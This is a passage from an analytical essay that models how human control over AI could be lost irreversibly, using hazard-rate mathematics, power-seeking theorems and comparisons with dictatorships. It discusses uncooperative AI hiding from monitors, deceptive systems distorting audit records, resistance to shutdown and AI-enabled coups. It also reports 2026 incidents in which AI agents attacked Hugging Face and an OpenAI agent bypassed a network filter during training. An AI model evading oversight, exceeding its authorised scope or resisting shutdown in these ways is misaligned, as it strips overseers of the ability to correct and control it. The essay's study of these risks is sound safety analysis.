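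Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. When AI labour equals human labour, the chance that a run ends well rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's level, and falls to 29% if it is higher. When AI labour is five times human labour, the chances are 79% and 22% respectively. Misbehaviour gives warning because new uncooperative systems take time to become harder to notice, and at first they make complex systems only slightly harder to watch.

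But a good record never proves that development is on a safe path. For every sampled run that ended well, EleutherAI found one that ended badly, with the observed rates of misbehaviour in the two runs staying within two percentage points of each other indefinitely. This is possible because the observed rate depends on both how much misbehaviour there is and how much of it people notice. People would see a rate of 7.2% if 9% of work were uncooperative and they noticed 80% of it, or if 24% were uncooperative and they noticed 30%.

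Evidence of a bad path can be more conclusive than evidence of a good one. By the time AI labour equals human labour, about a third of the runs are more than a percentage point away from every good path. An observed rate of 20% would be conclusive because the true rate can't be lower.

### Where the model stops applying

EleutherAI built the model for a world in which cooperative work greatly outweighs uncooperative work. In the model, uncooperative AI only hides and reproduces. If it became nearly as large as the cooperative pool, it might attack or try to capture that pool, and the cooperative pool might run out of capacity to correct it. Both effects would make the outcome worse than the model predicts. People might also react to a visible problem by moving money from AI development to safety, which would make the outcome better than predicted.

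Full uncooperative dominance and the plateau at 25% are therefore both well outside the model's intended range. EleutherAI doesn't consider the difference between a high plateau and full dominance meaningful. If its estimates are right, the model can support the claim that the share would probably pass 10% under present policies. It can't show that AI dominance would be an absorbing state, even though its equations have a resting point there.

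The estimates may well be wrong. Their biggest simplification is to assume that all of today's misbehaviour propagates to successor systems, when very little of it does. EleutherAI expects that proportion to rise as AI improves. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated, the long-run share would be about 1.5%.

Leakage could also rise as AI systems pursue broader goals that conflict more often with oversight. The model holds leakage constant in each run, but in *AI 2027* a new generation of AI suddenly turns against its developers. EleutherAI represents that generation with a leakage of 0.9. A jump of this size produces a visible hump in observed misbehaviour, and holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% would take 30 times as much monitoring and 30 times as much fixing. These figures depend on a loose reading of a story, and a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would give very different results.

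Failure is more likely when conditions vary over time. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate moderately during each run, the share of runs that ended well fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%, depending on how extreme the rare fluctuations were. An unfavourable spell can push the system into a state it doesn't return from, and favourable spells add little lasting safety to offset that risk.

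One objection is that deceptive AI would break the regular patterns that any simple model relies on. EleutherAI replies that a deceiver can distort the record of observed misbehaviour much more easily than it can change the rates of leakage and reproduction that drive the system. That may be true, but developers have to estimate those rates largely from the record, so a deceiver that distorted it could make the forecast badly wrong even if the equations were correct.

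Repeated audits of old models could help with this. A model that developers have stopped changing can't get better at evading notice, so improved audits should find more of its misbehaviour. Scores in Anthropic's model cards do tend to rise when newer audits re-examine the same models. This only weakly supports EleutherAI's model, because a stricter audit or one with more false alarms would also raise the scores. If an old model's scores eventually levelled off, though, developers could use the final level to estimate how much it had really misbehaved and how much the first audit had missed. EleutherAI recommends that developers keep old models and records of the models' work so that auditors can run this test.

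## Testing whether a loss of human power can be reversed

EleutherAI's equations have a resting point at full uncooperative dominance, but whether people in such a world could get out of it depends on what they could still do. A state is irreversible if it leaves humans no way to regain a substantial share of power, and this test applies whatever their present share.

The worked examples in this section are again illustrations, not estimates. This one compares two imaginary countries. In the first, AI systems run almost everything and the human share of power is about 0.1. But engineers can disconnect the data centres in an afternoon, the army still has human crews, and enough people know how to run farms and power stations that a shutdown would be unpleasant rather than deadly. In the second, ministers sign every budget, and the human share would be 0.6 if measured by who signs what. But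 the AI systems would keep running if the ministers stopped signing, and nobody could switch the systems off.

Suppose the first country takes ten years to return to a share of 0.8, while the second keeps its nominal 0.6 for ten years and then drops permanently to 0.05. If people give each year 1% less weight than the year before, the weighted average human share over all future years is 0.73 in the first country and 0.10 in the second.

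### Why a lasting loss needs a one-way step

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. The POWER of a state is the average reward per step that the agent could get from there with the best plan, averaged over many possible goals. The reward for the starting state doesn't count, because the agent has no control over it.

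Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most

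(c − b)(1 − γ)

where rewards range from b to c, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and then do whatever it would have done there, so it loses only about one step's reward.

If a single step lowers human POWER by much more than this, people can't undo it in one step with certainty. The way back might be longer or unreliable, or it might not exist. A large loss can also build up from many small steps that people could retrace. With γ = 0.99, fifty such steps could lower POWER by up to 0.5. But for any fixed number of two-way steps, the limit on the total loss shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so people who care about the distant future lose very little if they can retrace every step. A loss can be both large and permanent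 only if it includes at least one step that people can't reliably retrace.

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best plan in a world whose rules stay the same. A real society might have a return path and not know about it, or an opponent might block the path once people started down it. The result is still useful because it focuses attention on particular steps, such as giving up the last manual controls on a power grid, rather than on the overall share of work that AI does.

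### What counts as permanent

Two papers from 2026 define a permanent loss of human power differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that humans lose meaningful influence over civilisation and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. This definition is close to the return-path test. It also sets a high standard of proof, because a failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

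*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can't restore lost human capacity. People could still rebuild it in principle, but doing so would take so much effort for so long that no institution would find it rational.

Suppose a country could train enough doctors to replace its medical AI only by spending 15% of national income on training for thirty years. No health ministry would do this in normal times, so the country is past the reversibility threshold under the looser definition. But governments at war have spent far more than 15%, so a country might do it if its people were frightened enough. The loss therefore isn't permanent under the stricter definition. The looser definition is easier to apply because researchers can estimate costs, but it would classify some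 recoverable losses as irreversible.

Other writers define disempowerment by how much humans own. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live well but own only a tiny part of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. This outcome would pass the test for irreversibility if AI systems had claimed the rest and could defend it.

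The answer can also depend on what humans have power over. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Vladimir Nesov asked in reply which civilisation this meant. Humans might govern their own affairs indefinitely while having no say in a much larger AI civilisation around them.

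### The means of reversal

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to notice what is happening, decide what to do, act, and overcome obstacles. Regaining lost power requires the same abilities, and the table lists what would provide them.

| Means of reversal | How humans could lose it | What would show that it was going |
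|---|---|---|
| Force | Automated weapons and police replace people who could refuse orders | Commanders could carry out an operation even if every soldier refused |
| Computing power and energy | AI runs on hardware or power supplies that people can't cut off | Shutdown drills take longer or fail |
| Essential production | Food, water and medicine depend on AI | A city could manage for fewer days without AI |
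| Money and law | Governments stop needing people's taxes, or the law protects AI from shutdown | Income tax supplies less of state revenue, and companies ignore court orders about AI |
| Independent knowledge and skill | People stop practising, or learn about the world only through AI | Reviewers miss errors that testers have planted |
| Capacity to coordinate | Each company or country waits for the others to stop first | Agreements to pause lapse, or members break them |

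Humans would usually need several means of regaining power at once. Cutting off electricity to the data centres, for example, is no use if people then starve. If a return path needs four means and each has an independent 80% chance of working, the path works only 41% of the time, compared with 99.8% if any one of the four would be enough. Counting the remaining means could therefore mislead without some idea of how they depend on each other.

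Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest measuring how often people override AI decisions. A falling rate might mean that people have stopped checking, or that the AI is making fewer mistakes. Planting errors in the AI's decisions can separate these explanations, because a reviewer who is still paying attention should catch them.

Shu and Wei also propose three boundaries to keep humans in charge. AI systems would have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters and capital accounts. Without outside approval, they could expand their own permissions only up to a fixed rate. Shu and Wei present a theorem that human institutions stay in control as long as these boundaries hold, but in the proof they argue only that AI control has an upper limit, and don't show that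 the limit is below the human level. The third boundary also allows steady growth. An AI system that starts with no control and gains 1% of the human level each year would reach that level in a century.

The boundaries are still a reasonable list of steps to avoid. Shu and Wei expect competition to weaken these boundaries gradually. A company might first automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions, and each change would make sense by itself.

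GideonF asks how humans could lose power permanently even if developers knew how to build AI systems that shut down when asked. People might depend on the systems so heavily that nobody dares to shut them down. A company that shut its systems down might lose to competitors that kept theirs running. Parliaments might give AI systems a legal right not to be switched off arbitrarily. Owners might remove the off switch because a hacker could use it too.

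GideonF thinks a world of fully automated organisations could last for any length of time without counting as permanent disempowerment, as long as people kept vetoes that worked and might one day agree to use them. Agreement is difficult because each owner would like the others to use their vetoes first, so that its own automated organisation could overtake theirs before it used its veto.

One commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that humans don't have this kind of control today. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted a particular company to turn off a data centre couldn't reliably make it do so. So any measure of a decline in people's capacity to coordinate should start from what they can do now, which is often not much.

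AI that resists shutdown would threaten the means of reversal more directly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an AI system, unlike a train, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, maintains that such arguments need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. This disagreement doesn't affect the four cases above, because in each of them people either leave a working switch unused or give it up.

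### Labour and force as leverage over rulers

The ruler in Grossman's model of insurrection needs people to farm and fight, which gives them some leverage over him. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people partly because people bring in taxes and profits, and partly because they can vote a government out or threaten revolt. If AI did most jobs, investing in people would no longer pay. Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals.

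Drago and Laine's examples show that rulers who live on resource income don't always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison comes from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that welfare policy in such states reflects how rulers assess threats to their power. If so, people whose work a ruler doesn't need may still receive benefits from him as long as they can threaten revolt.

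Norway also gets part of its income from oil, and its people have done very well out of it. It already had a stable democracy and working courts when it found the oil. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with relatively high levels of democracy did not. If income from AI has similar effects, institutions that exist before it arrives are much more likely to work than ones people try to build afterwards.

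Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway and Saudi Arabia are both among the places they suggest for comparison, so a shift in revenue would show only that one source of leverage was weakening.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the use of force to seize power. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could remove this check if leaders had AI systems loyal only to them, if developers built secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopted, or if a small group had sole access to AI that was much better at planning or hacking.

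Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to cooperate in one, but software permissions might restrict an AI army more tightly than custom restricts human soldiers. The outcome would then depend largely on who could change the permissions.

A human dictator who took power this way could leave x close to 1, but the human share would be much less secure. GideonF suggests that a dictator might prefer a trusted AI system to any human successor. He could hand over power to it without the agreement of the many people whose consent would be needed in a democracy.

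### Svolik's model of dictators and their allies

Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) models how a dictator's allies can lose their hold over him. The dictator shares power with them but is tempted to take more, for example by promoting officers who owe their positions to him. The allies' main defence is the threat to overthrow him. But because he acts in secret, they see his moves imperfectly, and some of his power grabs succeed. Each success makes a future rebellion less likely to win. Past a certain point, rebelling is no longer worth the risk, and the threat no longer deters him. Most dictators don't get that far. Of those who lost power unconstitutionally in Svolik's data, about two thirds lost it to people inside the regime.

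A simplified version with numbers shows why small steps can be more dangerous than large ones. Suppose the allies get 100 points if a rebellion succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 30 if they submit. Rebellion succeeds with probability 1 minus the dictator's share of power, so it is worth trying only while his share is below 0.7. He starts at 0.4 and needs three grabs of 0.1 to be safe. If the allies have a 50% chance of noticing each grab in time to stop it, he has a 12.5% chance of reaching 0.7. If he makes six grabs of 0.05 instead, and the allies have only a 20% chance of noticing each one in time, his chance rises to 26%.

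In later work with Carles Boix, Svolik argued that councils and parties can make power-sharing last longer because they let allies see what the dictator is doing. This works only while the allies can still overthrow him. Audits of AI systems probably have the same limitation, because finding a problem early helps only if people can still stop it.

The comparison with AI works best for these two features, imperfect observation and a threat that weakens over time. People who rely on AI for essential production find it harder to threaten to shut it down, much as allies who have lost control of the army find it harder to threaten a coup. Allies who expect this also have a reason to rebel early, while they can still win.

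An established dictatorship often becomes open to challenge again when the dictator dies. An AI system doesn't age, so a trap that holds a country for thirty years under a dictator might have no comparable exit under AI. A successful coup also leaves the dictator's allies with a working state, while people who shut down AI lose the services it was providing. On the other hand, people can copy an AI system, test the copy in isolation and examine its internal workings, which a dictator's allies can't do to him. AI may also gain power because people hand it over, which leaves no hostile act for them to notice.

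### A ratchet with and without returns

Suppose humans start with control of five functions, such as defence, the power grid, food production, the courts and AI research. Each function passes to AI at a rate of 5% a year, independently of the others. If humans never take a function back, the average waits for the five successive handovers are 4, 5, 6.7, 10 and 20 years. The waits get longer because fewer functions remain under human control. On average, AI controls all five after about 46 years.

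Now suppose that humans also take back each lost function at a rate of 20% a year, as long as they still hold at least one. Let T(n) be the average time for the number of functions in human hands to fall from n to n − 1. Then:

T(n) = [1 + 0.20 (5 − n) T(n + 1)] / (0.05 n)

This gives T(5) = 4 years, T(4) = 9, T(3) = 31, T(2) = 194 and T(1) = 3,124. The total is about 3,360 years, although the handover rate is still 5%. Losing the last function takes nearly all of that time, because humans who have only one left usually recover another before they lose the last one.

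| Rate at which humans take functions back | Average time until all five are gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 years |
| 5% a year | 171 years |
| 10% a year | 569 years |
| 20% a year | 3,362 years |

The difference would be hard to see at first. After one year, humans hold 4.76 functions on average without returns and 4.78 with returns at 20%. After ten years, they hold 3.0 and 4.1. Counting how often governments and companies take functions back from AI would give a better early warning than counting how often they hand them over.

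Humans may also become unable to take functions back well before they have lost everything. Suppose they must hold at least three functions to take back another, because the attempt requires force, energy and food production. They then lose this ability when they hold only two of the five functions, which happens after about 44 years on average. Losing those two takes another 30 years, but by the return-path test humans' position is already irreversible.

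The example assumes that functions pass to AI one at a time. If a single event could transfer all five to AI, the long wait would give much less protection.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested some means of reversing a loss of human power. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and moved to contain them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it later paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*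 (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training of its most capable models. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

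Companies could still stop their own training runs and withhold their own models, and they were willing to do so even though they lost something by it. Noticing the problem was harder than stopping it, since OpenAI took a week after the July attack to trace it to its own agents. The decision was also up to a few executives. Because the companies chose to pause, these pauses give little evidence about whether a government could have forced them to.

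The capacity to coordinate looks weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different reasons, and Anthropic released a new model in the same week that OpenAI stopped training its own. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is GideonF's problem of the uncompetitive veto. At the end of November, Amodei was still only proposing a common waiting period for new models.

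None of these pauses affected AI systems that the public already depended on, so we can't learn anything about essential production from them. A hospital or port could find out more by switching off its AI systems for a day and seeing whether its staff could keep it running.

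## Adding random shocks: whether every mixed arrangement eventually ends

A mixed arrangement that is reversible today can still end through bad luck. Wars, software failures and disputed elections all disturb the division of power, and given enough time even a very unlikely run of them may happen. Whether a mixed arrangement can last for ever depends on how the yearly risk of it ending changes over time. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not estimates.

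### Why a chain with fixed chances always ends

Take a Markov chain with a finite number of states and fixed chances of moving between them. Suppose that from every state, some route leads to an absorbing state. The chain then reaches an absorbing state with certainty, for these reasons:

1. From each state, pick the shortest route to an absorbing state. Every step on it has a chance above zero, so the whole route does too.
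2. The list of routes is finite. Let N be the number of steps in the longest one and p the chance of the least likely one. Since p is the smallest of a finite list of positive numbers, it is above zero.
3. Wherever the chain is, it has at least a chance p of reaching an absorbing state within the next N steps.
4. The chance that it is still going after k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

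In the original three-state chain, the route from human control to AI dominance takes two steps and has probability 0.10 × 0.02, so N is 2 and p is 0.002. The chance of avoiding AI dominance for 1,000 years is then at most 0.998^500, or about 37%. The true figure is about 1 in 40,000, so the bound is very loose, but it is enough to prove that the chain is certain to reach AI dominance eventually.

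If human control is also absorbing, the mixed state is still certain to end, but the theorem does not determine which of the two absorbing states replaces it.

The proof fails if p can shrink towards zero, which can happen if the chances change over time or if the chain has infinitely many states. In either case, a mixed arrangement could last.

### How an arrangement could last for ever

The chance that a mixed arrangement lasts n years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where hₖ is its hazard rate in year k. If every hazard rate is below one, the arrangement has a positive chance of lasting forever exactly when the hazard rates have a finite sum.

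Suppose first that the sum of the yearly hazards is infinite. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h) for any hazard h, the chance of lasting n years is at most e^(−sum of the first n hazards), which falls to zero as n grows. Now suppose that the sum is finite. From some year onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The chance of ending in any of those years can't exceed that total, so an arrangement that gets that far will probably never end. It has some chance of getting that far, because only a finite number of years come first and none has a hazard of one.

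*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same condition for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The table applies the condition to four hazards. In the last row, t is the year, counted from 1.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
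| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 1% of itself a year | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, falling by 5% of itself a year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |

The hazard 1/(100 + t) keeps falling, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting forever. The chance of lasting t years is 100/(100 + t), which is 10% after 900 years and approaches zero. Over the first century, this hazard would be very hard to distinguish from a 1% hazard that falls by 1% a year, because both start near 1% and give similar chances of lasting 100 years.

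When a hazard falls by a fixed percentage each year, its sum over all future years is roughly the starting hazard divided by the yearly rate of decline. A hazard that starts at 1% a year has to fall by about 1.4% a year for a mixed arrangement to have an even chance of lasting for ever. If the hazard starts at 5% and falls by only 1% a year, the chance is under 1%.

If the hazard always stays above some minimum greater than zero, however low, the arrangement is again certain to end. But once the hazard settles at 1 in 100,000 a year, the arrangement lasts another 100,000 years on average, which most people would consider long enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that their extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

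Suppose a mixed arrangement can end in either human control or AI dominance, and both are absorbing states. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by 5% of its value each year, and a fifth of all endings lead to AI dominance, the arrangement has an 82% chance of lasting for ever, a 14.5% chance of ending in human control and a 3.6% chance of ending in AI dominance.

### What could make the hazard fall fast enough

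People could learn to prevent failures. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard of catastrophe or loss of control comes partly from running AI systems at a given level of capability and partly from raising that level. In the model's baseline, unrestrained development has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. A pause stops the hazard from raising capability, while the hazard from running existing systems continues but falls as safety knowledge grows.

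Suppose the existing systems carry a hazard of 10% a year when a pause begins, and research cuts that hazard each year to 36% of its level the year before. Over an endless pause, the hazard would add up to about 0.097, which gives a 9% chance of catastrophe. This assumes research never runs out of faults to fix.

Learning only from near misses would not stop a mixed arrangement from eventually ending. As the arrangement becomes safer, near misses become rarer, so people learn more slowly. Suppose a 1% yearly hazard produces enough near misses for people to cut it by 1% of its value in a year, and a 0.5% hazard only enough to cut it by 0.5%. Starting from 1%, the hazard after t years is then almost exactly 1/(100 + t). Learning twice as much from each near miss raises the chance of lasting 900 years from 10% to about 23%, but the chance of lasting for ever is still zero. To raise it above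 zero, people would have to find faults before they cause even a near miss.

Redundancy can make hazards very low, but keeping them falling takes continued effort. Suppose a mixed arrangement ends only if three independent safeguards all fail in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of failing each year. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If people add one more such safeguard every century, the arrangement has an 89% chance of lasting forever. But if there is a constant yearly chance that something disables all the safeguards at once, such as a hidden flaw in the software they share, the arrangement is again certain to end eventually.

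Dispersal in space could let mixed arrangements last indefinitely, even if the hazard to each settlement never fell. Suppose that each settlement with a mixed arrangement has a 0.1% chance a year of losing it permanently and a 0.2% chance of founding another like itself. Starting from one settlement, the chance that all of them eventually lose the arrangement is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. The theorem for finite chains doesn't apply because the number of settlements has no upper limit. However, the calculation assumes that settlements fail independently, and they might not, because AI software could spread between them by radio.

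### The time of perils

Whether risk will fall is also a central question in the philosophy of human extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord hopes humanity will instead reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low.

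*High risk, low reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, shows how much depends on this hope. In its simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whatever the risk is, because people saved this century will probably die in a later one.

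The answer changes if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a safe one. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) The value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. So people who think the risk is high can consider reducing it enormously valuable only if they also expect the danger to end soon.

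Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Ord suggests that humanity could mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world state would care about at most twenty times as many people as each of them does now, far short of the increase in concern needed. He also thinks settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters, which account for little of the total risk in Ord's estimates. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars.

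Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why risk could fall. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If more advanced technology would eventually bring safety, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

They then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. How fast it falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage and humanity may survive forever. If γ is exactly 1, the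 hazard falls in proportion to 1/t and catastrophe is certain. With γ = 1.5 and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year, the model gives a 65% chance of lasting survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, for treating consumption as the source of risk, when the greatest dangers come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend on technology, and believe the new model withstands his criticism. His other main objection still applies. The model assumes that the planner makes the best choices, but in practice each country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

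The result can also reverse if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This case seems close to one in which AI speeds up its own development while courts and regulators work at their usual pace. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, so growth can still be too fast.

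### From extinction to the division of power

The condition on the sum of the hazards applies unchanged to any permanent ending, as does the point about stagnation. A treaty that froze the present division of power without reducing the yearly chance of losing it would only delay the end.

If humans can return to a mixed state after losing it, the share of time they spend in one is more useful to know than whether each mixed period ends. For example, if the balance has a 0.1% chance of being lost each year and, once lost, a 1% chance of being restored each year, humans spend about 91% of the time in a mixed state in the long run, even though every mixed period eventually ends.

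Thorstad's calculation assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. People might live well under AI dominance, so the loss should instead be the difference in value between that future and one in which the mixed arrangement survives. Even with this change, protecting a mixed arrangement this century achieves much more if later centuries are safe than if they are not.

Some ways of preventing extinction would themselves end a mixed arrangement. Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity that manages every risk. If that entity were an AI system that no human could overrule, humanity would be safe from extinction but have no power.

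The argument from growing wealth is harder to apply to power. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner controls all the wealth and decides how much to spend on safety. In a contest between humans and AI, some of the wealth belongs to AI systems or to companies that gain by delegating to them. One commenter in a 2019 online discussion of an early version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection is stronger for power than for extinction, since a country that slows down to protect human control may lose its own power to a rival.

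*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if people fix an AI system's values before they realise that growth is raising the risk, the system may underestimate the danger and never take the measures that would reduce it.

### When a falling hazard is misleading

The failure rate among surviving mixed arrangements can fall over time even if no arrangement becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to fail sooner. Suppose half of all arrangements have a 2% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average annual risk starts at 1.05%. After a century, 13% of the fragile ones remain, compared with 90% of the sturdy ones, so the average risk among survivors is about 0.34%.

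A surviving arrangement has zero chance of lasting for ever, because the average risk of ending levels off at 0.1%. The average has so far fallen by about 1.1% of its value each year, and assuming that this decline continues would wrongly give the arrangement a 73% chance of lasting for ever.

This problem also arises with democracies. Old democracies rarely collapse, but this could be because democracy becomes secure with age or because the weak ones have already gone. In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, Svolik (2008) separates democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive because circumstances happen to be favourable. Nobody can directly observe whether a democracy is consolidated, so he uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that it is.

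Svolik finds that economic development, the type of executive and the type of dictatorship that came before affect whether a democracy consolidates, but not when an unconsolidated democracy collapses. The timing of collapse is associated only with recessions. He also finds that earlier studies greatly underestimated the risk of early collapse and overestimated the risk of late collapse, and that many existing democracies are consolidated.

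For AI, this suggests that a mixed arrangement's survival through quiet years is weak evidence of its strength. Survival through a severe recession or a major cyberattack would be better evidence. Even then, a few decades of data can't show that the hazard of collapse is zero. If 40 countries each had a hazard of 0.1% a year, there would be a 14% chance that none would collapse in 50 years, even though each would be certain to collapse eventually.

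An arrangement may also become secure against one threat but not another. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) finds that at some point in a democracy's life, the risk of a military coup drops sharply and stays low, but it finds no such drop in the risk of a takeover by leaders already in office. By analogy, a society might learn to stop AI systems from seizing power by force but remain exposed to systems that already run its ministries and gradually extend their authority.

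### Shocks that do lasting damage

Smaller shocks can matter if each one makes the next more dangerous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, in contrast to the decisive risk of a sudden AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes her account, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses.

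Suppose a mixed arrangement has a hazard of 0.1% a year and suffers a shock about once every ten years. Each shock adds 0.1 percentage points to the hazard. The table shows how much the outcome depends on whether people repair the damage.

| What happens after each shock | Chance of lasting 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| People repair the damage at once | 90% | 82% |
| People repair 5% of the remaining damage each year | 77% | 57% |
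| Nobody repairs it | 56% | 13% |

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a long slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is implausible, because people notice harm, organise and resist. In the table, this resistance would correspond to faster repair. Faster repair alone can't make the arrangement last for ever, because shocks arriving at a steady rate keep the hazard from falling to zero. For that, the shocks would also have to become rarer or less harmful.

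Resistance can also be a shock itself. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, before the AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A panic about losing control to AI could lead to strict limits on AI or to a reckless race to build it first, so it might shift power toward humans or toward AI.

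### Crossing the boundary early

Noise can end a mixed state while its equilibrium still exists. On the marble's track, the dip is at 0.6 and the hump at 0.3. Suppose progress in AI slowly moves the hump towards the dip. The dip disappears only when the two meet, but a random shock can push the marble over the hump long before then. Park and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping in their model of human skill.

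Suppose one shock arrives each year, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the marble rolls back to the dip before the next one.

| Distance from dip to hump | Average wait before a shock carries the marble over |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 billion years |
| 0.20 | 32,000 years |
| 0.15 | 740 years |
| 0.10 | 44 years |

Halving the distance to the boundary from 0.20 to 0.10 makes the wait for a crossing about 700 times shorter. If the equilibrium hasn't moved, the human share still stays near 0.6 in most years, so people who watched only the share would see little change. Real waits would probably be shorter than the calculated ones, since wars and financial crises produce extreme shocks more often than a bell curve predicts. To judge how long a mixed state will last, a modeller has to check that the equilibrium is stable and estimate both the size of the shocks and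 the distance to the boundary.

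## Applying the same test to human control over superintelligent AI

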